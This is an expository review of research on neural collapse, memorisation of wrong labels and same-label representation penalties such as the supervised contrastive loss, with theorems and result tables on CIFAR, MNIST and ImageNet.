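The shrinking of within-class variance in ordinary training is only one part of neural collapse. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three standard designs on seven image datasets, for 300 or 350 passes through the data, which took them well into the terminal phase. They observed four changes in all:

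1. The within-class variance of the training representations shrinks towards zero relative to the between-class variance.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another. The angles are as wide as possible, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1), which is 180° for two classes, 120° for three and 96.4° for ten. This shape is called a regular simplex.
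3. The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
4. The network comes to predict whichever class has the nearest mean.

Papyan and colleagues credit this geometry with better generalisation, among other benefits. Test accuracy rose between the start of the terminal phase and the end of training in 18 of their 21 combinations of dataset and design, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet, however, it fell for two of the three designs, by 1.0 and 2.7 points. They also chose each learning rate by its test error at the end of training, which biases the comparison in favour of the end. Even a real gain that coincided with collapse might not have been caused by it. Hui and colleagues also measured the representations of test images, which did not collapse in any of the settings they tried.

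### The same minimum whatever the labels mean

Why would training lead to this arrangement? Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, proved that it minimises both cross-entropy and the supervised contrastive loss. Their two theorems share three assumptions:

- The encoder is ideal, meaning that it can place the training inputs in any arrangement.
- Every class has the same number of training inputs.
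- There are at most h + 1 classes, where h is now how many numbers the encoder produces. A regular simplex with more corners than that does not exist.

Theorem 1 covers cross-entropy. It also assumes that no representation is longer than some limit ρ, since otherwise the encoder could keep lowering the loss by scaling everything up. Then, for any last-layer weights W,

cross-entropy ≥ ln(1 + (K − 1) · exp(−ρ · ‖W‖ · √K/(K − 1)))

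where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The loss equals this bound if and only if all inputs with the same label share one point, the K points form a regular simplex at distance ρ from the origin, and the weights for each class are the same positive multiple of its point. Weight decay on the last layer leads to the same arrangement, and also fixes the size of the weights.

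The four-input lookup encoder meets all these conditions. It has K = 2 and ρ = 1, and +1 and −1 form a regular simplex on a line. The last-layer weights are 5 and −5, so ‖W‖ is √50. The bound is therefore ln(1 + exp(−10)), or 0.000045, which equals the loss we found above. An encoder that had learned a general rule could not achieve a lower loss under the same limits.

Theorem 2 covers the supervised contrastive loss, summed over all possible mini-batches of one size (at least three). Every representation must have length ρ, which takes the place of the temperature τ, so τ = 0.1 corresponds to ρ² = 10. The loss is at its minimum if and only if all representations in a class share one point and the class points form a regular simplex. This is harder to prove than Theorem 1 because the best arrangement for a single mini-batch depends on how many inputs of each class it contains, so no arrangement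 is best for every mini-batch. Graf and colleagues checked the result on 12 points in three classes, where there are 167,960 possible mini-batches of nine. Numerical optimisation reached an average loss of 12.12016, against a theoretical minimum of 12.12015.

They left out the projection network that Khosla and colleagues use. With one, the theorem would apply only to the projected vectors z.

Neither theorem requires the labels to be related to the inputs. The labels only determine which inputs are grouped together. Shuffling the labels of a balanced dataset keeps the classes the same size, so both theorems also hold for the random-label test.

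Under the assumptions of Theorem 1, all inputs with the same label already share a point when cross-entropy is at its minimum. The pairwise penalty is then zero, its lowest possible value, so adding it does not change the best arrangements, however large λ is. The penalty therefore cannot favour a general rule over a lookup table at the minimum, because both can produce the same arrangement.

A network can still memorise even if the loss does not collapse each class to a single point. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives training configurations in which the best arrangement keeps some within-class variance, but an encoder that can place training inputs anywhere can memorise this arrangement too.

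### Collapse with random labels

An ideal encoder is a strong assumption that leaves generalisation out of the analysis. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) similarly treats the representations of the training inputs as free variables. It notes that such a model has "no hope of generalizing to a test set", because it doesn't define a representation for any other input.

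In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) studied the same kind of model, with cross-entropy and weight decay on both the last layer and the representations. They proved that when the classes are balanced and the encoder outputs at least as many numbers as there are classes, every global minimum is a collapsed simplex. If the encoder outputs more numbers than there are classes, there are no other local minima, and any other point where the gradient is zero has a downhill direction that training can follow. Gradient descent from a random start therefore almost always reaches collapse in this simplified problem.

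To test whether real networks behave like this, researchers replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one and trained ResNet-18s and four-layer fully connected networks of various widths. Wide enough networks reached zero training error, and their representations of the training images collapsed into the simplex. Narrower networks collapsed less and misclassified more of the training images. So low within-class variance on the training set is compatible with pure memorisation in real networks as well as in a contrived lookup encoder.

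Collapse also does not determine test accuracy when the labels are true. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with three optimisers and found collapse with all three, but notably different test accuracy. They note that infinitely many networks produce the same collapsed representations on a given training set but behave differently on other inputs. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) likewise concludes from the random-label evidence that we cannot infer from collapse whether a network generalises.

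### Training may stop short of the minimum

The theorems describe the best arrangement, but real training may not reach it. Graf and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each loss and compared the results with the theoretical minimum:

| Loss | Theoretical minimum | After 100,000 steps | After 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.0000764 | 0.000248 | 0.000227 |
| Supervised contrastive | 824.487 | 824.731 | 824.523 |

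Cross-entropy was still about three times its minimum after 500,000 steps. The two losses are on different scales, so comparing how far each is from its minimum is a poor way to judge which network was closer to collapse. When Graf and colleagues measured angles directly, they found that the supervised contrastive loss gave tighter classes, with the class means closer to a simplex.

Part of the gap comes from the network's design. A standard ResNet-18's encoder ends by replacing negative numbers with zero, so two representations can be at most 90° apart when measured from the origin, but a ten-class simplex needs 96.4°. Papyan and colleagues avoid this limit by measuring angles from the overall mean.

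Two losses with the same minimum can produce different networks if training stops before reaching it, because training can follow a different path under each loss. A wrong label affects one term in cross-entropy, but in the supervised contrastive loss it affects a term for every other input in the mini-batch with that label, and most of those inputs have nothing in common with the mislabelled input. Graf and colleagues suggest that these interactions explain why the time needed to fit the training data grows faster than the share of wrong labels under the supervised contrastive loss.

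In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue and colleagues (2023) studied theoretically whether supervised contrastive training keeps the differences between subclasses, such as breeds within the class "dog". In the setting they analysed, some solutions that minimise the loss keep these differences, while simpler ones lose them. Gradient descent learned the subclass features early and later unlearned them, which they conjecture is due to a bias towards simple solutions. The same loss can therefore produce quite different representations depending on when training stops.

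I think this is a good but limited reply to the objection. The same objection applies to cross-entropy alone, which a lookup table can also satisfy, yet networks trained with it on true labels usually generalise fairly well. The existence of a bad solution doesn't show that training will find it. But anyone who makes this reply has to give up the claim that a low penalty is evidence of a general rule, and make the weaker claim that training with the penalty is more likely to arrive at one.

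### Constraining an earlier layer

Another way to discourage memorisation is to apply the constraint to an early layer. To satisfy the constraint by memorising, the network must store the training set in the layers below the constrained one. An early layer has fewer layers below it, so they may lack the capacity to do this. In that case, the network can lower the penalty only by using patterns that many inputs share.

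A single linear layer can send inputs to arbitrary points only if the number of inputs is at most about the number of values in each input. With 2,352 values per CIFAR-10 image, a linear layer could not send all 50,000 training images to arbitrary class points.

Zhang and colleagues trained a network with just one hidden layer, of 512 units, and it fitted 99.34% of random CIFAR-10 labels. To fit the labels, the hidden representations only need to be linearly separable, which is less demanding than collapse. Still, the result suggests that a constraint would have to act very early in the network to rule out memorisation.

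Having fewer weights than training inputs does not rule out memorisation either. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that a network can memorise N inputs with a number of weights that grows roughly as √N, if the inputs are not too close together. If depth is limited to L layers, the number grows roughly as N/L. These networks need extremely precise weights, which ordinary training may never find. For trained networks, Attri and Guth estimated that the width needed to memorise random labels grows roughly as the 0.4 power of the training-set size. At that rate, memorising four times as many images would take a network about 1.7 times as wide.

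Limited capacity also makes it harder to merge inputs that belong together. Suppose class A contains the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), and class B contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), so an input is in class A if its two numbers are equal. For a linear first layer to have zero penalty, it must ignore the direction (1, 1) to merge the two A inputs, and the direction (1, −1) to merge the two B inputs. Together these directions span the whole plane, so all four inputs land on the same point and no later layer can separate the classes. Without the penalty, the first layer could pass on the difference between the two numbers, and the next layer could check whether it is zero.

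Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, found a similar loss of information in image networks. They split a ResNet-32 into modules and trained each with its own classifier and cross-entropy loss, without any gradient from later modules. Test error on CIFAR-10 rose steadily with the number of modules:

| Modules | 1 (ordinary training) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
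| Test error | 7.37% | 10.30% | 16.07% | 21.19% | 24.59% |

The early modules separated the classes better than the same layers did under ordinary training, but later modules added little. Wang and colleagues estimated how much information about the label each layer retained by training a new network to predict the label from that layer's output. The amount stayed constant through the network under ordinary training, but fell sharply in the first few modules when they were trained separately. They attribute this drop to small early modules keeping only what helps their own classifiers and discarding information that a deeper network could have used.

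To fix this, they trained each module both to minimise a label-based loss and to preserve enough information to reconstruct the image. When the label-based loss was a contrastive loss on same-label inputs, test error with 16 modules fell to 12.75%. In a four-module network, the first module did best with a small weight on the label-based loss, and the third with a larger one.

The danger is probably smaller for the proposal than this suggests, because cross-entropy at the output still sends gradients to every layer, which discourages early layers from discarding useful information. It is still a reason to keep λ small in early layers, though doing so also weakens the protection against memorisation.

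Some evidence suggests that inner layers are a better place to look for memorisation than the last one. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* argues that how well intermediate layers separate the classes may be closely related to generalisation. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that inner layers have low rank (they use few independent directions) after training on true labels, and much higher rank after training on random labels. In a preliminary experiment on 1,000 handwritten digits, Hui and colleagues found that the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first layer least. A penalty on an early layer would therefore require something that ordinary training does not already provide, unlike a penalty on the last layer.

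The lookup encoder shows that low cross-entropy and a low penalty on the training set don't guarantee accuracy on new inputs. A guarantee would need a further assumption, such as a limit on the encoder's capacity or low variance around the true class means over the whole population. Finding out how often training with the penalty still ends in memorisation when a general rule is available requires experiments that train the same network with and without the penalty.

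## Does the constraint stop a network from fitting wrong labels?

Wrong labels make memorisation easy to recognise. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "truck", nothing it shares with real trucks predicts that label, so a network that fits the label has almost certainly memorised the example. Researchers therefore replace a known share of the training labels in a correctly labelled dataset at random, then measure how well the network fits them and how accurate it is on correctly labelled test images. A same-label constraint also uses the wrong labels, so it rewards the network for representing the mislabelled cat the same way as the trucks.

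### Where ordinary networks store wrong labels

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) showed that networks trained on outputs alone tend to learn common patterns before they fit wrong labels. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) followed this process layer by layer in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*. They shuffled some of the labels in CIFAR-100 and trained several networks, including VGG-16 (a 16-layer image network), for up to 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), without weight decay or other safeguards against overfitting. With half of the labels shuffled, the networks at first assigned many of the mislabelled images to their true class, even though this increased the training loss. They switched to the wrong labels only later.

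To locate the switch, they measured how easily flat boundaries could separate the mislabelled images in each layer, both by shuffled label and by true class. When test accuracy was at its peak, the separation by true class improved in the deeper layers, and there was no sign of grouping by shuffled label. By the end of training, the last few layers had grouped the images by shuffled label and lost some of the grouping by true class. The early layers had hardly changed.

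They then reset only the last convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filters all over the image) of the fully trained VGG-16 to its weights from an earlier epoch. The three layers after it kept their final weights. This restored the network to more than 90% of the test accuracy it would have had if training had stopped at the best moment. Feldman and Zhang had already found that most memorisation happens in the encoder, and this result indicates that much of it happens near the encoder's end.

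Stephenson and colleagues explain the delay through the gradient. The label-dependent part of the last layer's gradient is each unit's deviation from its overall mean activation, averaged over the examples with a given label. Correctly labelled cat images share features, so their contributions add up, whereas the contributions of images randomly labelled "cat" mostly cancel because those images have little in common. Early training therefore follows the correct labels, while in the last phase both groups contribute about equally. Vanishing gradients do not explain the slow change in the early layers, since the gradients there stayed large until well after memorisation.

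### What a memorising network still represents

A network that has fitted wrong labels can still hold information about the true classes. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2025) looks for this information with probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to a layer's representations after the network is trained. For each class, the main probe finds a flat subspace through the origin that captures 99% of the variation in the representations of the training images with that label. It then assigns a new image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the image's representation.

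The probe uses the same corrupted labels as the network, so it has no extra information. Even so, it was usually much more accurate on test images. The table gives the relative improvement over the network's own test accuracy, using the best layer and averaging over three training runs:

| Network and data | 20% of labels randomised | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10.9% | 31.6% | 75.0% | 159.9% |
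| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.5% | 33.5% | 84.9% | 189.0% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 33.6% | 53.1% | 64.9% | 45.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.4% | 20.3% | 67.3% | 119.2% |

On MNIST with 80% of the labels randomised, the network scored 34% and the probe more than 80%. On Fashion-MNIST the figures were about 25% and 75%. Five other standard probes did about as well, so the result does not depend on the subspace method.

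Part of the explanation is that a probe averages over many examples. When 80% of labels are replaced at random from ten classes, some of the replacements are correct, so about 28% of the images labelled "3" are threes, while each other digit makes up about 8%. A subspace fitted to thousands of these images mostly reflects the threes, whereas the network has enough capacity to fit each label individually.

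When Ketha and Ramaswamy fitted the probe with the true labels instead, it reached a test accuracy of 95% on MNIST and 69% on Fashion-MNIST, even on networks trained on entirely random labels. On CIFAR-100, it reached only 4%, where guessing gives 1%.

These numbers should be compared with results from an untrained network, which also preserves much of the information in an image. Wei and colleagues include this comparison in their definition of "benign memorisation". A network that has fitted random labels meets the definition only if a probe fitted with true labels does better on its encoder than on the same encoder before training.

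Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, make a similar comparison for the probe that uses corrupted labels. The probe scored well above chance before the network had any training. For ResNet-18 with heavily corrupted labels, the probe on some early layers of the untrained network beat the best test accuracy that the network ever reached. The probe's accuracy on the earliest of these layers stayed flat throughout training, so a good deal of the ResNet-18 result in the table probably comes from the probe and the images. In most of the other networks, the probe's accuracy rose along with the network's in the first epochs. The network's accuracy then fell sharply, while the probe's fell less and levelled off. This pattern is better evidence that training produced useful features and that memorisation only partly destroyed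 them.

The same paper shows that some of this information remains in the last hidden layer. Ketha and Ramaswamy built a linear probe for that layer and replaced the network's output weights with it. In many cases, this raised test accuracy without further training.

Stopping early would often have worked as well. On MNIST, the best early-stopped network stayed above 90% accuracy with 80% of the labels randomised. But the probes show that a network trained with cross-entropy can output the label "truck" for a cat while its hidden representation still resembles a cat's. A same-label constraint on that layer would penalise the remaining difference between the representations of the cat and the trucks. This could make the wrong label harder to fit, or it could erase what the network still represents about the true class.

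### How long each loss takes to fit wrong labels

Graf and colleagues measured the first of these effects. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a rising share of randomly flipped labels, and recorded how many steps it took to reach zero training error. Each run had up to 100,000 steps with mini-batches of 256, or about 512 epochs. They compared three ways of training:

- Cross-entropy in the usual way.
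- Cross-entropy with the last layer's weights fixed in advance at the corners of a simplex.
- The supervised contrastive loss, followed by a linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder.

With both versions of cross-entropy, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the share of flipped labels. With the supervised contrastive loss, it grew faster than that on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the contrastive network could not reach zero training error once more than 80% of the labels were flipped.

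This is a large difference for two losses that have the same minimum. Fixing the output weights in a simplex did not produce the same slowdown, so the difference is not due to the simplex being hard to reach.

However, the failure above 80% was observed only over the 100,000 steps, and the learning rate shrank during them. The comparison also slightly favours cross-entropy, because it trains the encoder directly to classify the training images, while the contrastive loss leaves classification to a linear layer added afterwards.

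Graf and colleagues attribute the slowdown to conflicts between a mislabelled image and the others with its label. The number of same-label pairs grows with the square of the class size, and they also use this to explain why the limit at 80% appeared on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, compared with 500 in CIFAR-100.

We can check this account by counting. Random replacement leaves the classes about the same size, so the number of same-label pairs in CIFAR-10 hardly depends on the noise level. What changes is the proportion of wrong pairs, whose two images belong to different true classes. If a share p of the labels is random, that proportion is 0.9 × (1 − (1 − p)²):

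| Share of labels randomised | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pairs among all same-label pairs | 32% | 58% | 76% | 86% | 90% |
| Wrong pairs for each right pair | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 9.0 |

Graf and colleagues found that fitting time grew ever faster as label noise increased, whereas the number of wrong pairs rises quickly at first and then levels off. The ratio of wrong pairs to right ones matches the fitting time better, since it increases about thirteenfold between 20% and 80% noise. Perhaps a network can make exceptions for a few mislabelled images while the right pairs hold each class together, but struggles to once the wrong pairs greatly outnumber them. Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 doesn't settle this, because CIFAR-100 has smaller classes but also ten times as many of them. Training on CIFAR-10 with fewer images per class would be a cleaner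 test.

### Slower fitting does not guarantee better accuracy

Graf and colleagues suggest that the supervised contrastive loss implicitly guards against fitting random labels. But a network that fails to fit wrong labels can still learn poor representations, and the time-to-fit experiment did not include test accuracy under label noise.

Li, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Selective-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained encoders on CIFAR-100 and tested them by classifying each test image by a vote among its 200 nearest training images. The vote appears to use correct labels, so the score measures what the representation contains. Encoders trained with the ordinary supervised contrastive loss scored 72.66% when the training labels were correct, 58.32% when 20% were random, and 41.00% when 80% were. An encoder trained with a contrastive loss that ignores labels, treating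 only altered copies of the same image as alike, scored 56.23%, so training with 80% random labels was worse than training without labels.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Inclusive Theoretical Framework of Robust Supervised Contrastive Loss against Label Noise*, found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a linear classifier on the encoder. The supervised loss was better at low noise, but its performance dropped severely as the noise increased.

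Neither comparison includes cross-entropy. For that, the most direct test comes from Yi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On Learning Contrastive Representations for Learning with Noisy Labels*. They kept cross-entropy and added a penalty on pairs of images, as in the original proposal. One version of the penalty rewards a pair for having a high cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two representations. The other uses a logarithm of the same quantity. These are the test accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs:

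| Share of labels randomised | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 93.97% | 88.51% | 82.73% | 76.26% | 59.25% | 39.43% |
| With the cosine penalty | 93.58% | 86.05% | 82.34% | 74.35% | 54.83% | 40.96% |
| With the logarithmic penalty | 94.29% | 93.05% | 92.16% | 87.34% | 83.66% | 81.65% |

The cosine penalty lowered accuracy at every noise level except 90%, where the difference is within the variation between runs. This happened even though the method doesn't use the given labels to choose pairs, and penalises a pair only if the network's own predictions for the two images agree with enough confidence. The logarithmic version chooses pairs the same way and was far more accurate than cross-entropy alone, so a pair penalty can help, but its effect depends heavily on the formula.

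These figures are each method's best results, so they understate the damage from memorisation late in training. For cross-entropy with 80% label noise on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues averaged accuracy over the last ten epochs and got 26.1%, compared with 59.25% here. The two papers used the same type of network, though other settings may differ.

### What happens when training pulls mislabelled inputs together

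The two penalties differ in which pairs they pull hardest. If the representations are at an angle θ, the pull of the cosine penalty is proportional to sin θ, and that of the logarithmic penalty to 1/tan(θ/2):

| Angle between the two representations | 10° | 60° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of the cosine penalty | 0.17 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Pull of the logarithmic penalty | 11.4 | 1.73 | 1.00 |

Early in training, the network brings correctly labelled images of the same class close together, and the cosine penalty then has little effect on them. A mislabelled image is still far from the others with its label, so its pairs dominate the gradient and the penalty pulls it into the wrong class. Yi and colleagues designed the logarithmic version so that pairs that already agree have the most influence instead. By the same reasoning, the squared-distance penalty and the centre loss should be especially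 vulnerable to wrong labels, because their pull grows with distance. The MMD penalty should be less vulnerable, because distant points barely affect it.

Some wrong pairs do more harm than others. Li and colleagues also tried flipping CIFAR-100 labels only to other classes in the same broad group. With 40% of the labels flipped in this way, about 48% of same-label pairs are wrong, compared with about 36% when 20% of the labels are random. Yet the ordinary supervised contrastive loss scored 68.00% with the within-group flips and only 58.32% with the random labels. Pulling two similar classes together evidently distorts the representation less than pulling together unrelated images.

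Some pairs of mislabelled images are useful. Two cats both labelled "dog" form a correct pair, because they belong to the same class even though both labels are wrong. This helps to explain the results when Li and colleagues gave their method perfect knowledge of which labels were correct. With the similar-class noise, the method scored 71.45% on CIFAR-100 using only the correctly labelled images and the pairs among them. It scored 73.43% using all same-label pairs, right and wrong, and 76.56% using every correct pair and no wrong ones. The wrong pairs therefore lowered the score by about three points in this setting.

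The representation can also be much better than the classifier on top of it. When Li and colleagues removed the selection of trustworthy examples and pairs from their method, the classifier reached 49.9% on the same task, while the nearest-neighbour vote reached 68.7%. The representation still contained much of the information about the true class, as in the probe experiments.

A further cost falls on images that the network has never seen. Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, measured it in two-class problems taken from four image datasets, with between 2.5% and 40% of the labels corrupted. They used fully connected networks with nine hidden layers of 2,048 units, and repeated each experiment ten times. They defined two quantities:

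- Memorisation is the total distance between the representations of the mislabelled training images and the mean representation of test images from their true class.
- Dilation is the within-class variance of the test images relative to their between-class variance.

If the network moves its representation of a "1" mislabelled as "0" over to the zeros, it tends to move those of similar, new 1s part of the way too, so the representations of test images of 1s spread out (dilation). For networks trained with cross-entropy, the square root of dilation rose roughly linearly with memorisation, as long as memorisation was not large.

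Networks trained with label smoothing fell on the same line. This variant of cross-entropy replaces the target probabilities 1 and 0 with, for example, 0.95 and 0.05, which reduces the benefit of complete certainty about a label. These networks memorised less at the same noise level and nearly always had better test accuracy. Squared error followed a different curve, so the relation depends partly on the loss.

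Nguyen and colleagues turned this observation into a mathematical model. Let d be the distance between the two class centres, η the share of wrong labels, r the spread of each class, and C a constant that describes how flexible the network is. Let m be how far the network moves the mislabelled inputs from the centre of their true class. The model requires

η · m ≤ C · r / d

The network can therefore move mislabelled inputs further only by letting the classes spread out more. Within this model, and for low noise, label smoothing provably leads to less spread relative to the distance between the class centres than cross-entropy does.

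A fully satisfied same-label constraint would place the mislabelled inputs at the centre of the wrong class, so that m = d. The spread must then be at least η · d²/C. With d = 1 and C = 0.5, 10% wrong labels would require a spread of 0.2, and 20% would require 0.4. So the model predicts that when a network clusters wrongly labelled training data perfectly by label, its clusters on new data will be looser. This is an extrapolation, because Nguyen and colleagues did not train with a same-label constraint, which might change C. They also assumed the linear relation instead of deriving it. Their model covers only two classes and ignores memorisation of correctly labelled examples.

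### Deciding which pairs to trust

The constraint makes wrong labels harder to fit when it is applied using the correct labels. Yi and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, using either cross-entropy or their contrastive penalty, and then retrained only the last layer on corrupted labels. With the contrastive encoder, the last layer fitted fewer of the wrong labels and was more accurate on test images. If all the cats are in one tight cluster, a linear layer can hardly label some of them "truck" without mislabelling the rest. Their theoretical guarantee that the ideal representation discards information about wrong labels also assumes that the penalty compares images of the same true class.

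In practice nobody knows which labels are right, so successful methods have to estimate which ones are. Yi and colleagues rely on the network's predictions, which tend to be more confident for correctly labelled images early in training. Their method improved on cross-entropy by less on two datasets with naturally occurring label errors than it did with artificial noise. Accuracy rose from 83.18% to 86.71% on animal photographs with about 8% wrong labels, and from 70.88% to 72.71% on clothing photographs with about 40%.

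Li and colleagues look at each image's neighbours instead. Their procedure is:

1. Train the encoder for one epoch with a contrastive loss that ignores labels.
2. For each image, find the 250 training images with the most similar representations, and trust its label if it agrees well enough with theirs.
3. Form same-label pairs from the trusted images, and use the similarities within these pairs to set a threshold.
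4. Add any other same-label pair whose similarity exceeds the threshold, which can bring in two cats that both carry the label "dog".
5. Apply the supervised contrastive loss to the chosen pairs and the label-free loss to the remaining images, then repeat the selection at the next epoch.
6. After this training, fine-tune the network with a new classifier on the trusted images.

With 80% random labels on CIFAR-100, the nearest-neighbour score rose from 41.00% for the ordinary supervised contrastive loss to 62.49%. The label-free encoder scored 56.23%. With 90% random labels on CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned network reached 81.9% test accuracy, compared with 16.8% for cross-entropy.

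Much of that last gain does not come from same-label pairs. A rival method, which starts from an encoder trained without labels and then trains the network to stay close to its early predictions, reached 86.2% on the same task. Li and colleagues' own result fell from 81.9% to 67.5% when they changed how they altered the images during contrastive training. On a set of photographs collected from the web, the two methods scored 79.96% and 79.93%. When the same networks classified ImageNet photographs, the method using selected pairs did better, with 76.84% against 71.23%.

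Simply adding the supervised contrastive loss to the label-free one helps little either. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Helping Contrastive Learning* (2023) found that noisy labels had only a limited effect on the representations when a network was trained on both losses, and that using only the better of the two losses was already a strong baseline.

Cui and colleagues change the loss. They write its expected value under label noise as a weighted sum over pairs of true classes, where pairs from different classes get positive weight once some labels are wrong. From this they derive a condition for a contrastive loss to be robust to label noise, and show that the standard supervised contrastive loss doesn't meet it. Adding a second term designed to meet the condition significantly improved accuracy under noise. Their framework also covers using only an image's nearest neighbours as its positives,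 which gives a theoretical reason why selecting pairs by similarity helps.

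## Does it improve accuracy on new data of the same kind?

With correct labels, a same-label constraint usually raises test accuracy a little, and more when there are few training examples. The gains are small when the comparison network already has good safeguards against overfitting. In one set of experiments, the opposite constraint also helped.

### Handwritten digits with few examples

Belharbi and colleagues tested their pairwise penalty on the MNIST digits, with training sets of 1,000 to 50,000 images. They started with a fully connected network whose hidden layers had 1,200, 1,200 and 200 units. They ran each experiment seven times, discarded the best and worst results, and averaged the rest. These are the test errors when the squared-distance penalty acts on one hidden layer at a time:

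| Training examples | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 11.24% | 7.17% | 5.63% | 1.66% |
| Penalty on the last hidden layer | 9.50% | 6.24% | 5.05% | 1.73% |
| Penalty on the second hidden layer | 12.32% | 7.29% | 5.84% | 1.97% |
| Penalty on the first hidden layer | 12.74% | 7.26% | 5.87% | 1.95% |

With 1,000 training examples, applying the penalty to the last hidden layer prevented about 174 mistakes on the 10,000 test digits. Collecting 2,000 more labelled digits would have prevented about 407. With 50,000 examples, the network trained with the penalty made seven more mistakes, which is within the variation between runs.

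On the two earlier layers, the penalty raised the error at every training-set size. Belharbi and colleagues suggest that early layers compute features that several classes share, so it is too early to separate their representations by class. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' experiments, where early modules trained to separate the classes on their own discarded information that later layers needed.

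Blot and colleagues found the reverse for *SHADE*, which worked better when applied to all layers than to the last one alone. The two results are compatible because the *SHADE* formula does not use the class label. An early unit that detects a stroke can therefore satisfy the formula without responding the same way to every image of a 3.

### The distance measure and the type of network

Belharbi and colleagues then kept the penalty on the last hidden layer and compared three distance measures. They also tried LeNet, a small convolutional network that suits images better. The test errors were:

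| Training examples | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no penalty | 11.24% | 7.17% | 5.63% | 1.66% |
| Squared distance | 9.50% | 6.24% | 5.05% | 1.73% |
| Manhattan distance | 10.92% | 7.22% | 5.79% | 1.47% |
| Angle | 10.71% | 6.89% | 5.25% | 1.37% |
| LeNet, no penalty | 7.27% | 4.02% | 2.90% | 1.23% |
| Squared distance | 5.05% | 2.85% | 2.37% | 1.04% |
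| Manhattan distance | 4.60% | 4.30% | 3.14% | 2.08% |
| Angle | 7.66% | 4.26% | 3.12% | 1.97% |

The 4.60% error for LeNet with the Manhattan distance is probably a misprint, because the error on the separate validation set was 6.70% in that setting and the same penalty made LeNet worse at every other size.

The squared-distance penalty was the most reliable, with a lower error than the unpenalised network in seven of eight comparisons. The angle penalty helped the fully connected network at every training-set size, including 50,000 examples, but made LeNet worse at every size. So knowing that a penalty makes the representations of same-label inputs more alike is not enough to predict whether it will help.

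The difference may come partly from scale, since shrinking all the representations lowers the squared distance between them but not the angle. Training to reduce squared distance may therefore also limit the overall size of the representations, and the comparison networks had no such limit.

The squared-distance penalty also reduced LeNet's error on harder versions of the task. With 1,000 examples, it cut the error from 10.72% to 7.74% on digits with random noise in the background, and from 15.34% to 11.18% on digits with pieces of CIFAR-10 photographs behind them. These proportional reductions of 28% and 27% were slightly smaller than the 31% on plain digits, although one might expect the penalty to help more here because it rewards a network for ignoring irrelevant backgrounds. With 100,000 examples the error still fell, from 2.01% to 1.64% on noise and from 2.55% to 2.21% on photographs.

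These gains depended on the activation function, the operation each unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs. The penalty helped in layers with a bounded function, such as the logistic sigmoid, whose output lies between 0 and 1. It did not help in layers with an unbounded function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Belharbi and colleagues do not explain this, but scale may again be the reason. A sigmoid unit can output nearly 1 for every three and nearly 0 for every eight, so outputs match within each class but differ between classes. In a ReLU layer, shrinking all the representations may be an easier way to reduce the distances within a class. Most image networks since then use ReLU, so this is a serious limit on the original penalty. The supervised contrastive loss, another same-label constraint, doesn't have this limit because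 it rescales representations to a fixed length, and it works with ReLU networks.

### CIFAR and ImageNet

Graf and colleagues compared the supervised contrastive loss with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-18 and no projection network. They trained each version with and without data augmentation, which here means randomly cropping and flipping the training images. As in their experiments on wrong labels, they also included cross-entropy with fixed output weights. These are the test errors:

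| | CIFAR-10, no augmentation | CIFAR-10, augmentation | CIFAR-100, no augmentation | CIFAR-100, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 16.4% | 6.3% | 41.8% | 27.0% |
| Cross-entropy, fixed output weights | 14.7% | 6.2% | 41.3% | 26.3% |
| Supervised contrastive | 13.8% | 5.7% | 41.5% | 24.9% |

Matching the errors to the losses assumes that the paper lists the three losses in its usual order. This assumption is consistent with the paper's statement that the contrastive loss generalised better.

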